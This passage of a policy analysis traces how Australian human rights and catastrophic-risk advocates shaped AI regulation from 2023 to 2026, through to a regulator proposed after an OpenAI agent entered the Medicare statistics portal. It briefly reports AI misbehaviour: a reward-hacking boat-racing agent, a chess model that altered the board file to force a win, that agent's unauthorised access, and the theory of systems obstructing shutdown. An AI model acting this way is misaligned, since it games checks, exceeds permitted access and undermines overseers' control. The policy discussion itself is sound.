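The two human rights bodies disagreed about whether to define high-risk AI with a list. The institute preferred to treat the setting as one factor among several. Farthing and colleagues gave the example of an AI tool that manages a hospital's stationery. If all AI in health care were high-risk, the hospital would have to test and certify the tool, even though it could hardly hurt anyone. A supermarket that secretly matched customers' faces to their social media profiles might escape those requirements, because shops seem harmless. The Australian Human Rights Commission also wanted principles, but thought businesses would find a list of definite cases helpful. The difference matters little in practice, except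 in borderline cases where a company wants to argue that it is exempt.

The institute would also count a system's benefits when deciding whether it was high-risk. This seems a mistake, because a model can be both very useful and very dangerous. Its usefulness doesn't justify less testing, though it is a reason to let people use the model after it has been tested.

Farthing and colleagues said they had reached no conclusion on general-purpose models and looked forward to discussing them with experts such as the Gradient Institute. In 2023 the Gradient Institute had criticised the government for overlooking the dangers of frontier models. The human rights institute was therefore directing officials to a body that agreed with the catastrophic-risk advocates about the main gap in the government's approach.

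It had also begun to discuss loss of control, which its 2023 submission had left out. Husic had said the government was considering a "kill switch" for AI that behaved unexpectedly. Farthing and colleagues used a factsheet by Nik Samoylov of the Campaign for AI Safety to explain the idea, and acknowledged the theory that an advanced system might obstruct people who tried to stop it. They doubted that a switch was the best answer, because a government that relies on one has already let the danger go too far. They thought careful testing and outside supervision from the start would probably work better, but asked the government to keep considering a switch. Their position is sensible, but testing can miss problems, and a switch is meant for those cases.

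Good Ancestors thought some of the duties, especially the one to identify and manage foreseeable risks, could make a real difference at the leading AI companies. Its main objection was to applying one set of duties to everyone, which it expected to cause overregulation, underregulation or both. Rules strict enough for a company that trains frontier models could overwhelm a small business that uses a chatbot, while rules that suit the small business would be too weak for the developer. Officials had partly addressed this by giving developers and deployers different tasks and asking for ways to reduce the burden on small firms. But the same ten duties would still have been the starting point for every general-purpose model.

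The Australian Human Rights Commission found the proposed regulator too narrow, because it would only monitor and enforce, and again asked for an AI Commissioner. The Commission now suggested that this office have a role in enforcement, but it formally recommended the 2021 version of the office, which lacked the power to issue fines that someone would need under an AI Act.

### A recruitment tool that rejects disabled applicants

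Suppose an employer buys software that reads job applications and rejects the weakest. The developer trained it on the records of successful employees, few of whom had long gaps in their work history. The software gives applicants with such gaps lower scores, and so rejects many people who once stopped work because of a disability. It has no data on disability, and nobody meant it to discriminate.

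The guardrails would cover this tool because of its use. The developer would have to check that the training data were representative, test the results for different groups, keep records and certify compliance before selling the software. The employer would have to train someone to oversee it, tell applicants that AI was involved and deal with complaints. Testing is the most valuable of these duties because it can reveal the problem before anyone misses out on a job. It is also difficult, since disabilities vary greatly and applicants often do not disclose them, so a tool could pass tests for sex and race and still treat disabled people unfairly.

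A developer might also avoid examining its own system too closely. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of hiring algorithms, and Farthing and colleagues cited reports that companies had sidestepped the requirement or failed to publish poor results. They therefore wanted outside auditors to certify most high-risk systems, and a regulator to certify the riskiest. The government had left open whether developers could certify their own systems.

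If the tool goes on sale anyway, a rejected applicant needs a remedy. The guardrails would let the applicant complain to the employer. Farthing and colleagues would add a "piggy-back" provision, modelled on Victoria's human rights charter, that would let someone who already had a legal claim use a breach of the guardrails to support it. For example, the applicant could sue for disability discrimination and point out that nobody had tested the software properly. The employer would be liable unless it could show that someone else, such as the developer, was responsible.

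That would spare the applicant from working out which company to blame. They would still have to prove discrimination, and the Commission warned that opaque software can make this almost impossible. The institute had reservations about letting people sue over a breach alone, because someone could then claim without having suffered harm. It also suggested reducing the liability of organisations that had complied in good faith. An applicant might then recover less because the software had passed a test that did not cover their disability.

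The Australian Human Rights Commission's proposal would put hiring on the list of high-risk uses, making it harder for the employer to argue that the tool was low-risk. It would also require any information given to people who challenge a result to be understandable and accessible, which matters if the applicant is blind or has an intellectual disability. But the Commission's example was AI used "to make" employment decisions, and a software company might say that its product only ranks candidates for a manager. The European Act exempts some preparatory tools, and the Australian government was considering similar exemptions.

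The institute's approach handles a ranking tool better because it looks at the effect on applicants. However, the company would apply the test to itself first. Farthing and colleagues wanted to let an independent authority review these assessments, perhaps only when the company asked. A company that suspects the answer will be unwelcome has little reason to ask, so this review should be compulsory for hiring.

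Duties designed for frontier developers would not cover the recruitment tool, because such software can be quite simple. Good Ancestors wanted such tools addressed too, and had asked for action on algorithmic bias in 2023. But if the government responded to the group's warning about overregulation by reducing the duties on ordinary employers, rejected job applicants would be among the first to lose protection.

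### A model that could help someone make a pathogen

Suppose an overseas company offers a chatbot that millions of people use for ordinary work. If someone asks the right questions, the chatbot will also guide them through the laboratory steps for making a dangerous virus.

If the law regulated only uses, the company could argue that it had never intended or foreseen this one. The government's other category avoids this argument because its duties would apply to any general-purpose model. The developer would have to consider how people might misuse the model, protect it from theft, and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. A company training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous abilities would also have to tell the Australian government about the training.

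Several of the duties that help a job applicant would be useless against an attacker who uses a chatbot's advice to start an epidemic. The attacker already knows he is using AI, so disclosure would make no difference. A complaints process would not help the victims, and human oversight would not prevent the attack because the person overseeing the chatbot's advice is the attacker.

The most serious gap is that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set no level of danger at which releasing a system would be illegal. It suggested that a severe risk found in testing might lead a company to reconsider release. Certification would show that the company had followed the required steps, not that the model was safe. The duty to report training would give the government a warning but no power to intervene. In 2023 Good Ancestors had wanted the much stricter approach of keeping unproven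 frontier models out of New South Wales.

The institute's submission contains a possible solution, although Farthing and colleagues had not settled their view on general-purpose models. They wanted a minister to be able to declare a system high-risk or prohibited if it placed an unjustified restriction on human rights. They were thinking of technology such as software that claims to detect a person's sexual orientation from their face. A minister might use the same power against a model that could help cause a pandemic, since a pandemic threatens the right to life. The minister would first need reliable advice that the model was dangerous. The AI Safety Institute that Good Ancestors wanted could provide that advice, so the two proposals would work better together.

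The Australian Human Rights Commission chose the kind of law best able to regulate developers, but did not say what the law should require of them. Its examples of prohibited uses were some kinds of facial recognition, sexual deepfakes and social scoring, in which a government or company rates people by their behaviour. It also proposed including human rights in developers' risk assessments. This might lead a conscientious developer to test whether a model helps with pathogens, but a developer could also write briefly about rights and release the model without that test.

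Even Good Ancestors' focus on frontier developers misses some biological AI tools, which are specialised for designing proteins or genomes and so are neither general-purpose nor especially large. These tools might count as high-risk because of their foreseeable misuse, but their developers could point to the vaccines and medicines they are meant for. DNA orders would therefore still need screening under an AI Act.

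A more basic problem is that the developer and the attacker may both be overseas. Good Ancestors wanted Australia to be "courageous" and write rules that influenced companies' behaviour worldwide. The institute had evidence that Australian rules might not do this. Global companies used to apply European rules everywhere because it was simpler, but Farthing and colleagues reported that Meta let Europeans, but not Australians, opt out of having their personal data used to train its AI. Meta told the Australian Parliament that no Australian law required it to offer that choice.

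The example supports the institute's case for regulation, because a local law would give Australians the same choice as Europeans. A good Australian law would be enough in the recruitment case, but the pathogen case also requires other countries to act. If a company made its model safer only for Australian users, an attacker elsewhere could use the original, and the virus could still reach Australia.

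### The requests of 2025

In January 2025, Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) made an economic case to Treasury for an Australian AI Safety Institute. The charity argued that an institute would speed up the adoption of safe AI by addressing public concern, and would help Australian companies sell AI testing services. It cited estimates that AI could be worth between $45 billion and $600 billion a year to Australia by 2030. That range is too wide to show much about the value of an institute, but an argument about economic growth was more likely to interest Treasury than one about extinction.

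Catastrophic-risk advocates asked for both an AI Safety Institute and an AI Act in open letters in March and May 2025, around the federal election. The two requests complement each other, because an institute can find that a model is dangerous, but nobody has to act on that finding unless a law requires it. Asking for an Act brought these advocates closer to the human rights advocates, who had been calling for one since 2023.

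In August 2025 Lorraine Finlay also called for an AI Act, which was already the policy of the Australian Human Rights Commission. In its October submission, the Commission had complained that the government had yet to implement most of its 2021 recommendations, and had asked for a clear timetable. It had also warned that an AI Act would be "neither a panacea nor a timely solution" to the most pressing problems, so it wanted other reforms to continue, citing the new criminal law on sexual deepfakes, which Parliament had passed without waiting for a general law on AI.

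The government was divided by then. Husic had concluded from two years of consultation that AI needed an economy-wide approach, while his successor as industry minister, Tim Ayres, preferred to rely on existing regulation. Good Ancestors published a report on how well Australia's regulators could deal with different threats from AI, timed for the government's Economic Reform Roundtable. In its press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, Good Ancestors concluded that both men were partly right. It said existing regulation could address some risks if it had enough funding and coordination, but general-purpose AI created some new risks that required new measures.

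That is very close to the method the Human Technology Institute had recommended in 2023. The bodies that already enforce discrimination and employment law would do most of the work on the recruitment tool, but no existing regulator has an obvious duty to inspect the dangerous chatbot's model before release. The conclusion suited Good Ancestors, which already wanted an AI Act, but the organisation conceded a larger role to existing regulation than a campaigner for a new law needed to.

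### Coordination, or the same conclusion twice?

The two groups probably reached the idea of an AI Act separately. The government had listed an Act as one of three options, so it is unsurprising that several organisations chose it. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended the Act, which was Option 3, along with investment in Australian AI. The think tank Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended an AI Act and an AI Commissioner. So did the consumer group CHOICE's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), which also recommended that all general-purpose AI count as high-risk. Good Ancestors could have reached the same position as the Human Rights Commission independently, just as the science academy and the consumer group could.

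The short deadline also makes joint planning in 2024 unlikely. Respondents had about four weeks, less than half as long as in 2023, and Good Ancestors said it had no time to coordinate the views of its own campaign, Australians for AI Safety. Negotiating a common position with a university institute and a statutory commission would have taken even longer.

The submissions differ as one would expect if the two sides had worked separately. The Commission did not mention general-purpose models, which were Good Ancestors' main concern, and Good Ancestors' summary does not mention human rights. Where the two sides agreed, it was often for different reasons. Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* describes a Treasury consultation that began in October 2024, in which the charity argued that consumer law would run into difficulties because AI's capabilities had advanced faster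 than its safety. Farthing and colleagues also expected difficulties, but because a defect in an AI product may appear only after the sale.

The two human rights bodies cooperated more closely with each other. The institute took its presumption of liability from the Commission's 2021 report, on which Santow and Farthing had worked. The Commission gave in-principle support to the institute's model law on facial recognition. Both openly acknowledged that they shared people, proposals and sometimes wording.

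The links between the two sides are weaker. The institute cited Samoylov's factsheet and respected the Gradient Institute's expertise, so it was reading work by people concerned about frontier AI. The clearest link through shared signatures is the 2026 letter on synthetic DNA, signed by John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia and Greg Sadler. It shows a digital rights group and a catastrophic-risk group could agree on a narrow measure, but it was not about an AI Act. A person's signature also shows only that they agreed with the text, not that they took part in a campaign.

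Better evidence of coordination would be a joint submission, an exchange of drafts before publication, or records of meetings at which the groups divided the work. Signatures from the institute's directors or the Commission's leaders on the 2025 letters would also be some evidence. The evidence would be most convincing if each group asked for something that mattered mainly to the other. For instance, the Commission might call for dangerous-capability tests on frontier models, and Good Ancestors might call for a rejected job applicant's right to an explanation.

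An Act could include both groups' preferred duties, like the two sets of rules the Gradient Institute proposed in 2023. Disagreements would more likely arise if ministers wanted a shorter bill or could fund only one new regulator. The government left the guardrails out of its National AI Plan in December 2025, before either group had to say which duties it would give up to get the rest.

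## What has each side gained or lost since the AI Safety Institute was announced?

Between November 2025 and December 2026, the federal government gave the catastrophic-risk advocates the institute they had asked for and promised binding duties for frontier developers. It dropped the mandatory guardrails, which would also have covered employers, banks and other organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. Human rights advocates got renewed promises on privacy and automated decisions. This is nearly the reverse of 2024, when the Senate committee's recommendations were closer to the human rights advocates' concerns. An OpenAI agent probably did more than any advocate to bring about the promised duties, which are not yet law.

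### How each side received the institute

Both groups welcomed the institute on 25 November 2025, the day ministers announced it, but they wanted it to do different work.

Greg Sadler said the AI Safety Institute would not have happened without the hundreds of people who signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). Alexander Saeri, one of the researchers behind the 2024 University of Queensland survey, wanted the institute to have a mission statement centred on frontier risks. He accepted that AI's other problems deserved attention, but thought this institute had to concentrate on severe or catastrophic harm. Sadler had earlier suggested in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute* that it be called a security institute, because he saw malicious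 use and loss of control as national security problems.

Edward Santow, co-director of the Human Technology Institute, mentioned everyday harms such as scams, deepfakes and damage to privacy and consumer rights (UTS Human Technology Institute, 2025). He also cited Robodebt as a reason for government to lead in developing and overseeing trustworthy technology. His co-director Nicholas Davis asked the government to draw on the experience of "people most at risk from AI systems that go wrong" and said people would judge the AI Safety Institute partly on its independence from vested interests.

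These hopes require different kinds of work. Welfare recipients can point out problems that a laboratory test of the software might miss. But nobody has comparable experience of a model that helps design a pathogen, so testers have to look for that danger before it harms anyone. One institute could do both kinds of work, but it would need different staff for each.

The announcement had support well beyond the two groups. Information Age reported that Toby Walsh's reaction was "Bravo!" and that the Business Council of Australia had already asked for such a body. Electronic Frontiers Australia had also asked for one. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions expected the institute to help hold technology companies to Australian law, which was optimistic because the institute has no enforcement powers.

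### What the institute does

The institute has about $30 million for its first four years, or roughly $7.5 million a year. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, compared its budget with those of similar bodies overseas. It gets somewhat less than Singapore's, which has around $11 million a year, and Canada's, which has around $50 million over five years. Britain's gets £66 million a year and employs more than 100 technical staff. OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, so it spent the equivalent of the institute's four-year budget in less than half a day. Testing a model costs far less than building one, but the institute still has to pay for computing power and compete with such companies for staff.

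The AI Safety Institute is part of the federal industry department, not an independent body, as ABC News (2026) reported when Kate Conroy became its first general manager in May. The newsletter article *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* criticised the institute's lack of real powers. Being inside the department may also create a conflict of interest, because Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, is trying to attract AI investment to Australia. Sadler warned senators in 2024 that promoting adoption competes with safety.

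Conroy is a philosopher and an air force reservist. Paul Salmon was due to join her in July to lead research on safety science, the study of how accidents happen in complex systems. Other staff have worked at Britain's institute and at Google DeepMind. In May the government signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods and expertise. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies and takes part in joint international tests, including of AI agents.

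Department papers released under freedom of information law set a deadline of 30 April 2026 for the institute to begin testing frontier models in-house (Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026)). By July it was testing them with technical partners. That is useful progress, but it doesn't show whether the institute can run difficult tests on its own yet.

Two research projects were under way by then. In one, the institute and the Gradient Institute are studying how large numbers of AI agents interact. If thousands of businesses used agents to negotiate contracts and manage deliveries, for example, the agents might cause problems together even if each worked as intended, just as careful drivers can end up in a traffic jam. A malicious instruction could also spread from one agent to the next. Such failures would be a problem for human rights advocates too, because a presumption of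 liability works best when one organisation is clearly responsible for a decision.

CSIRO leads the other project, on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It is studying how humans can oversee and check very capable systems at scale. Good Ancestors raised the same problem in 2023.

The institute's stated remit covers both frontier models and everyday harms. The department's papers describe separate work on monitoring "upstream risk and downstream harm". Conroy told a forum in July that she planned to deal with immediate harms, especially those affecting marginalised and vulnerable people, as well as frontier risks. That is close to what Davis wanted and broader than the mission Saeri had in mind. However, the two research projects are mainly about frontier systems, so catastrophic-risk advocates have gained more from the institute's first months.

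### The National AI Plan

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, a week after announcing the institute. The Plan aims to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. It ruled out a standalone AI Act and the mandatory guardrails, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called this "a major reversal".

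The government now planned to rely on existing laws and deal with problems as they arose, although its own consultations had found those laws inadequate. Fraser (2026), a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* that the Plan did not acknowledge this contradiction. He traced the change in approach to May 2025, when Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry minister. He also criticised the government for spending 15 months and $200,000 convening an expert advisory body, then scrapping it in February 2026 with little explanation.

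Digital Rights Watch was the most hostile of the main human rights organisations. In its *Media Release* (2025), the group welcomed more power for regulators, the ambition to reform privacy law and the role promised to workers, but dismissed these as aspirations. It wanted separate AI legislation and named harms already occurring, such as racial and gender bias in health care and chatbots that promote suicide. Its head of policy, Tom Sulston, called risk-management plans and testing basic demands to make of any technology company. He thought the government was postponing regulation to chase "the fantasy of AI productivity gains".

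Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed* reported that Electronic Frontiers Australia again asked for a rights-based law modelled on the European Union's AI Act. This was a change from August 2023, when the group thought Australia probably needed no technology-specific legislation. Its chair, John Pane, compared the Plan with the "light touch" privacy principles of 2000, which he considered an abject failure caused by poor design, regulatory capture and pressure from big business. The comparison is a reasonable warning about weak rules, but it doesn't show that existing law will fail wherever people use AI.

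Davis was much milder. He thought the Plan used "all the right language" and put workers and communities at its centre, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025). He wanted urgent action on privacy, because people may not know that a company has collected their data, let alone used it to refuse them a service or charge them more. He also compared the change Australia needed with the product liability reforms of the mid-20th century, which made companies responsible for selling unsafe goods. The article does not quote him on the loss of the AI Act his institute had proposed in 2023. A university institute that advises government and business has more reason to stay on good terms with ministers than a campaign group does, but Davis may also have thought that privacy reform was the change he could still get.

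Good Ancestors appears to have published no response to the Plan. It too missed out on an AI Act, which its 2025 white paper for the new ministers had requested along with an institute (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*). When the government announced the institute, Australians for AI Safety said it would keep pressing for regulation of high-risk AI. Without an Act, no AI law would require developers to act on the institute's findings.

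Human rights advocates still lost more. An institute that studies recruitment tools and advises regulators is a poor substitute for binding duties to test them and deal with complaints. The government confirmed that it was relying on existing laws when it answered the Senate committee in April 2026.

### Charlton's two horizons

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, tried to hold the two agendas together in a speech in Sydney in July 2026. Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*, divided AI safety into two horizons:

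- **Near-term risks** include chatbots and games that are unsafe for children, faulty AI in medical devices, harmful surveillance of workers, and unfair automated decisions about welfare.
- **Frontier risks** include AI agents that act with less human oversight, the spread of dangerous biological knowledge, chatbots that influence what millions of people believe, and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend.

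Charlton, a minister, said good policy would keep both horizons in view "without letting either one crowd out the other". He took up the worry behind the distraction argument and applied it in both directions.

He used examples from experiments to show that misalignment was a real problem. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and outscored every human player without finishing the race. Much later, other researchers asked advanced models to beat a strong chess program. One model that was losing altered the file recording the positions of the pieces, which forced its opponent to resign. These examples are good evidence that a system can satisfy its instructions in ways nobody wanted, but much weaker evidence of how often this would happen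 in ordinary use or how much damage it would do.

Charlton was reassured that people had found such behaviour in tests before it could appear "in the wild". But OpenAI's agent had already entered the Medicare statistics portal about four weeks earlier, and the government did not know. This supports his case for acting early but counts against his confidence that testing was catching the failures in time.

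He also argued that it might be too late to respond by the time the evidence of frontier risk was undeniable, which is essentially the catastrophic-risk advocates' argument from irreversibility. For near-term risks, he relied on the regulators of consumer goods, medicines, workplaces and online safety, using existing laws that the government would strengthen where necessary. He said this would produce rules faster because those regulators already understood their industries.

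Human rights advocates might accept relying on existing law in principle, since the Human Rights Commission and the Human Technology Institute both wanted to start with it. But they complain that it has gaps and that regulators lack resources. The speech mentioned neither human rights nor extinction, so both groups could find their concerns in it but not their preferred language. The omission of human rights matters because a consumer regulator chooses which cases to pursue, while the advocates want the person affected to have a right to an explanation or a remedy.

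Charlton's best example for linking near-term and long-term risks was a system that screens welfare claims while pursuing goals slightly different from those its designers gave it. Such a system could repeat the harm of Robodebt even if no official had chosen a faulty rule. Preventing that would take both alignment research and a fair process for challenging decisions.

He also compared AI with aircraft, which cannot fly without a certificate of airworthiness, and said unaligned systems should not run critical infrastructure. But at that point his government had no plan to make AI developers obtain anything similar. In the speech, he treated the two groups' concerns as compatible but offered neither group the law it wanted.

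### The framework of July 2026

In a larger change of policy, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new Office of AI in his own department on 15 July to draft national standards, with a bill expected in early 2027, Information Age reported. Seven months after ruling out a standalone AI Act, the government was planning a law on AI, though not the one either group had asked for.

Most of the Albanese Government's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) is about data centres and copyright. Large data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their electricity use when the grid needed it, and use water as efficiently as possible. Companies would need artists' permission to train AI on their work. Safety gets little attention beyond a mention among the requirements for data centres and a promise of consumer safety priorities to come.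 When National Cabinet (2026), the meeting of federal, state and territory leaders, discussed the new laws in August, it too dealt with the energy, water and land that data centres need.

These were popular causes, and the announcement also helped to settle an argument within the Labor Party. Middleton (2026) reports in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that some members wanted to minimise regulation and offer frontier companies legal exemptions, while others wanted to restrict AI heavily. Albanese asked people to imagine how different things would be if governments had set limits on social media a decade earlier. Both human rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates could use that argument, because social media has harmed individuals and has also shown how hard it is to regulate companies once they are powerful.

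Lorraine Finlay replied the next day. She welcomed the framework as a step forward but said an important element was missing, and she asked for human rights to be a "central and express" part of it. The word "express" is important because, if a law on AI does not name human rights, officials who write the detailed standards can meet every requirement on power and water without considering whether people can challenge an automated decision. But her article did not ask for a particular law or office, although the Commission had long wanted both an AI Act and an AI Commissioner.

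Finlay also argued that protecting rights would help the economy, because people use technology they trust. Sadler had made a similar case for the institute, and Charlton told Middleton that safety and opportunity were "fused", so the government would achieve both or neither. This argument appeals to ministers, but it is weaker than all three suggest. Australians already use AI widely, as Middleton noted, even though most don't trust it. Distrust may slow adoption in hospitals or banks, but it hasn't stopped people from using chatbots. People should also have a right to challenge unfair decisions whether or not it helps the economy grow.

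Electronic Frontiers Australia had a mixed reaction. Pane (2026) supported the move from voluntary guidelines to binding rules, but was sceptical about enforcement and doubted the standards would be as strong as Europe's. He described the environmental part as little more than a plan to make a plan. He treated affordable housing, energy and water as human rights that should come before the wishes of technology companies. He also asked for a 12-month moratorium on building data centres while researchers studied the risks. The moratorium would give the government time to check its assumptions, but would do little for someone rejected for a job by biased software.

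Digital Rights Watch's main criticisms of the National AI Plan still applied, because the government had offered binding rules for data centres but had not revived the guardrails for organisations that use AI.

There was also a gap on the catastrophic-risk side. Brendan Walker-Munro, a law lecturer at Southern Cross University, said that using generative AI to develop a biological weapon might not be illegal in Australia (Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*). He compared it with ordering all the parts of a machine gun and leaving them unassembled on a coffee table, which suggests he was thinking of preparation rather than a finished weapon.

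### What does "safety" mean?

On 20 July, several ministers issued a joint list of AI safety priorities. The list began with a digital duty of care, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026). This would be a legal duty on companies to take care to prevent foreseeable harm from their online services. Fraser's summary of the list also includes:

- consultation on a second round of privacy reform;
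- AI safety at work;
- consumer risks, such as surveillance pricing, in which a company uses what it knows about a customer to set the price;
- rules for the government's own automated decisions.

Most of the priorities in Fraser's summary could have come from a human rights advocate, and none is about pandemics, loss of control or the testing of frontier models. Yet a week earlier, Charlton had said that the defining question of AI safety was whether humans remained in control of what AI does.

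Fraser therefore questioned the policy's coherence, thinking that the priorities fitted awkwardly under the name of AI safety and that most were old policies the government had neglected. In July 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended rules for automated decisions. The Attorney-General had committed to the privacy consultation in 2024, and the government had promised the duty of care late that year. Treasury had reported in October 2025 that consumer law was basically fit to deal with AI, which made it strange to present consumer risks as a new priority nine months later.

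His criticism of the delays is convincing. The different meanings of "safety" are less of a problem in themselves, since governments use the word for both food and aircraft without much confusion. They become a problem if nobody knows which agency is responsible for which danger, or if a minister can answer a complaint about one kind of safety by announcing progress on another. For example, a minister might respond to a question about biological misuse with a promise about surveillance pricing, or to one about unfair welfare decisions with a study of AI agents.

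Fraser wanted the AI Safety Institute to have more money, a clearer remit, greater independence and stronger powers to hold companies accountable. He also thought the duty of care could unify the policy because it would apply to many kinds of service. It might work well for chatbots that encourage self-harm, a danger companies can now foresee. It would be harder to apply to a new ability that the developer hadn't expected, and a court case after a pandemic would be too late to prevent the harm.

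### The regulator announced in November 2026

The Medicare breach brought the government much closer to what catastrophic-risk advocates wanted. After OpenAI disclosed the breach in September, the prime minister's department (PM&C) led a rapid review. The AI Safety Institute and the Office of AI took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

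PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that advanced AI would probably remain difficult to predict, monitor and control. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and was poorly prepared for this kind of incident. The immediate harm was small. Albanese said the agent reached public and non-public files but obtained no personal details (EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026)). But the review treated the breach mainly as a warning about larger incidents, as Good Ancestors has long asked governments to do with small failures.

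The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. ABC News reported that the regulator would enforce standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, with financial penalties that the government has yet to set. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the companies' main duties would be to secure their models during development and use, assess the risks, report incidents, allow third parties to evaluate their models, and keep disclosing how they manage safety and security.

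The government is also considering changes to criminal law that could make companies responsible for failing to prevent harmful AI behaviour. In *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, Mills (2026) expected legislation in early 2027, but EconoTimes reported that the government had set no timetable and would consult further before drafting.

This is the closest the government has come to the "meaningful obligations" on frontier developers that Good Ancestors sought in 2024, though the charity appears to have published no response. Third-party evaluation would also bring Australia closer to treating AI like aircraft, the comparison Charlton made, and the regulator could act on problems that the institute finds. But none of the duties White listed would by itself stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. That depends on what the regulator is allowed to do after a bad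 result, which the government has not explained.

Human rights advocates gained much less. Mandatory incident reports might expose some harm to individuals, and tests of frontier models might include checks for bias. But neither a small company that sells recruitment software nor an employer who uses it is a frontier developer, so a rejected applicant would still depend mostly on the discrimination and privacy laws that the advocates consider inadequate.

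The review's approach to AI companies should also worry anyone who shares Davis's concern about vested interests. It recommended closer cooperation with frontier companies, including possible staff exchanges, and called for the companies to establish research in Australia. Cooperation makes sense because developers know more than anyone else about how their models behave. But an official who has just come from OpenAI, or hopes to work there next, may find it harder to criticise the company. The government would need clear rules about conflicts of interest.

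### Requests and outcomes

The government's adoption of a request does not prove that its advocates caused it. Sadler credited the institute to campaigners, who had asked for it early and repeatedly. But Australia had also made an international commitment in 2024, other countries had already built similar bodies, and business groups were in favour. The Royal Commission gave the government a reason to regulate automated decisions that was separate from advocates' requests. The November regulator followed a breach that advocates did not cause, although their years of warnings about rogue AI may have made it easier for ministers to see the breach as a safety problem and choose a remedy.

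Good Ancestors has at least gained standing. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) lists the charity among the Australian civil society and industry contributors to the review. This shows that experts valued its contribution, but not that it changed any ministerial decision.

| Request | Who asked | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australian AI Act | Both groups | Ruled out in December 2025 as a standalone law; the government now plans narrower laws on data centres, AI training and frontier companies |
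| AI Commissioner | Human rights advocates | Not adopted; the planned safety regulator would cover frontier companies, and the Office of AI is part of the prime minister's department |
| AI Safety Institute | Catastrophic-risk advocates, with support from Electronic Frontiers Australia and others | Operating since 2026 with about $30 million over four years and no enforcement powers |
| Privacy reform | Human rights advocates | Partly adopted in a 2024 law; in July 2026 the government again promised to consult on a second round |
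| Rules for automated decisions | Human rights advocates | Some privacy-policy disclosures become compulsory on 10 December 2026; the framework for government decisions was still only a promise in July |
| Federal Human Rights Act | Human rights advocates | Not part of the framework announced on 15 July 2026; later status uncertain |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | Catastrophic-risk advocates | Not a condition of import permits when the open letter asked for it in May 2026; later status uncertain |
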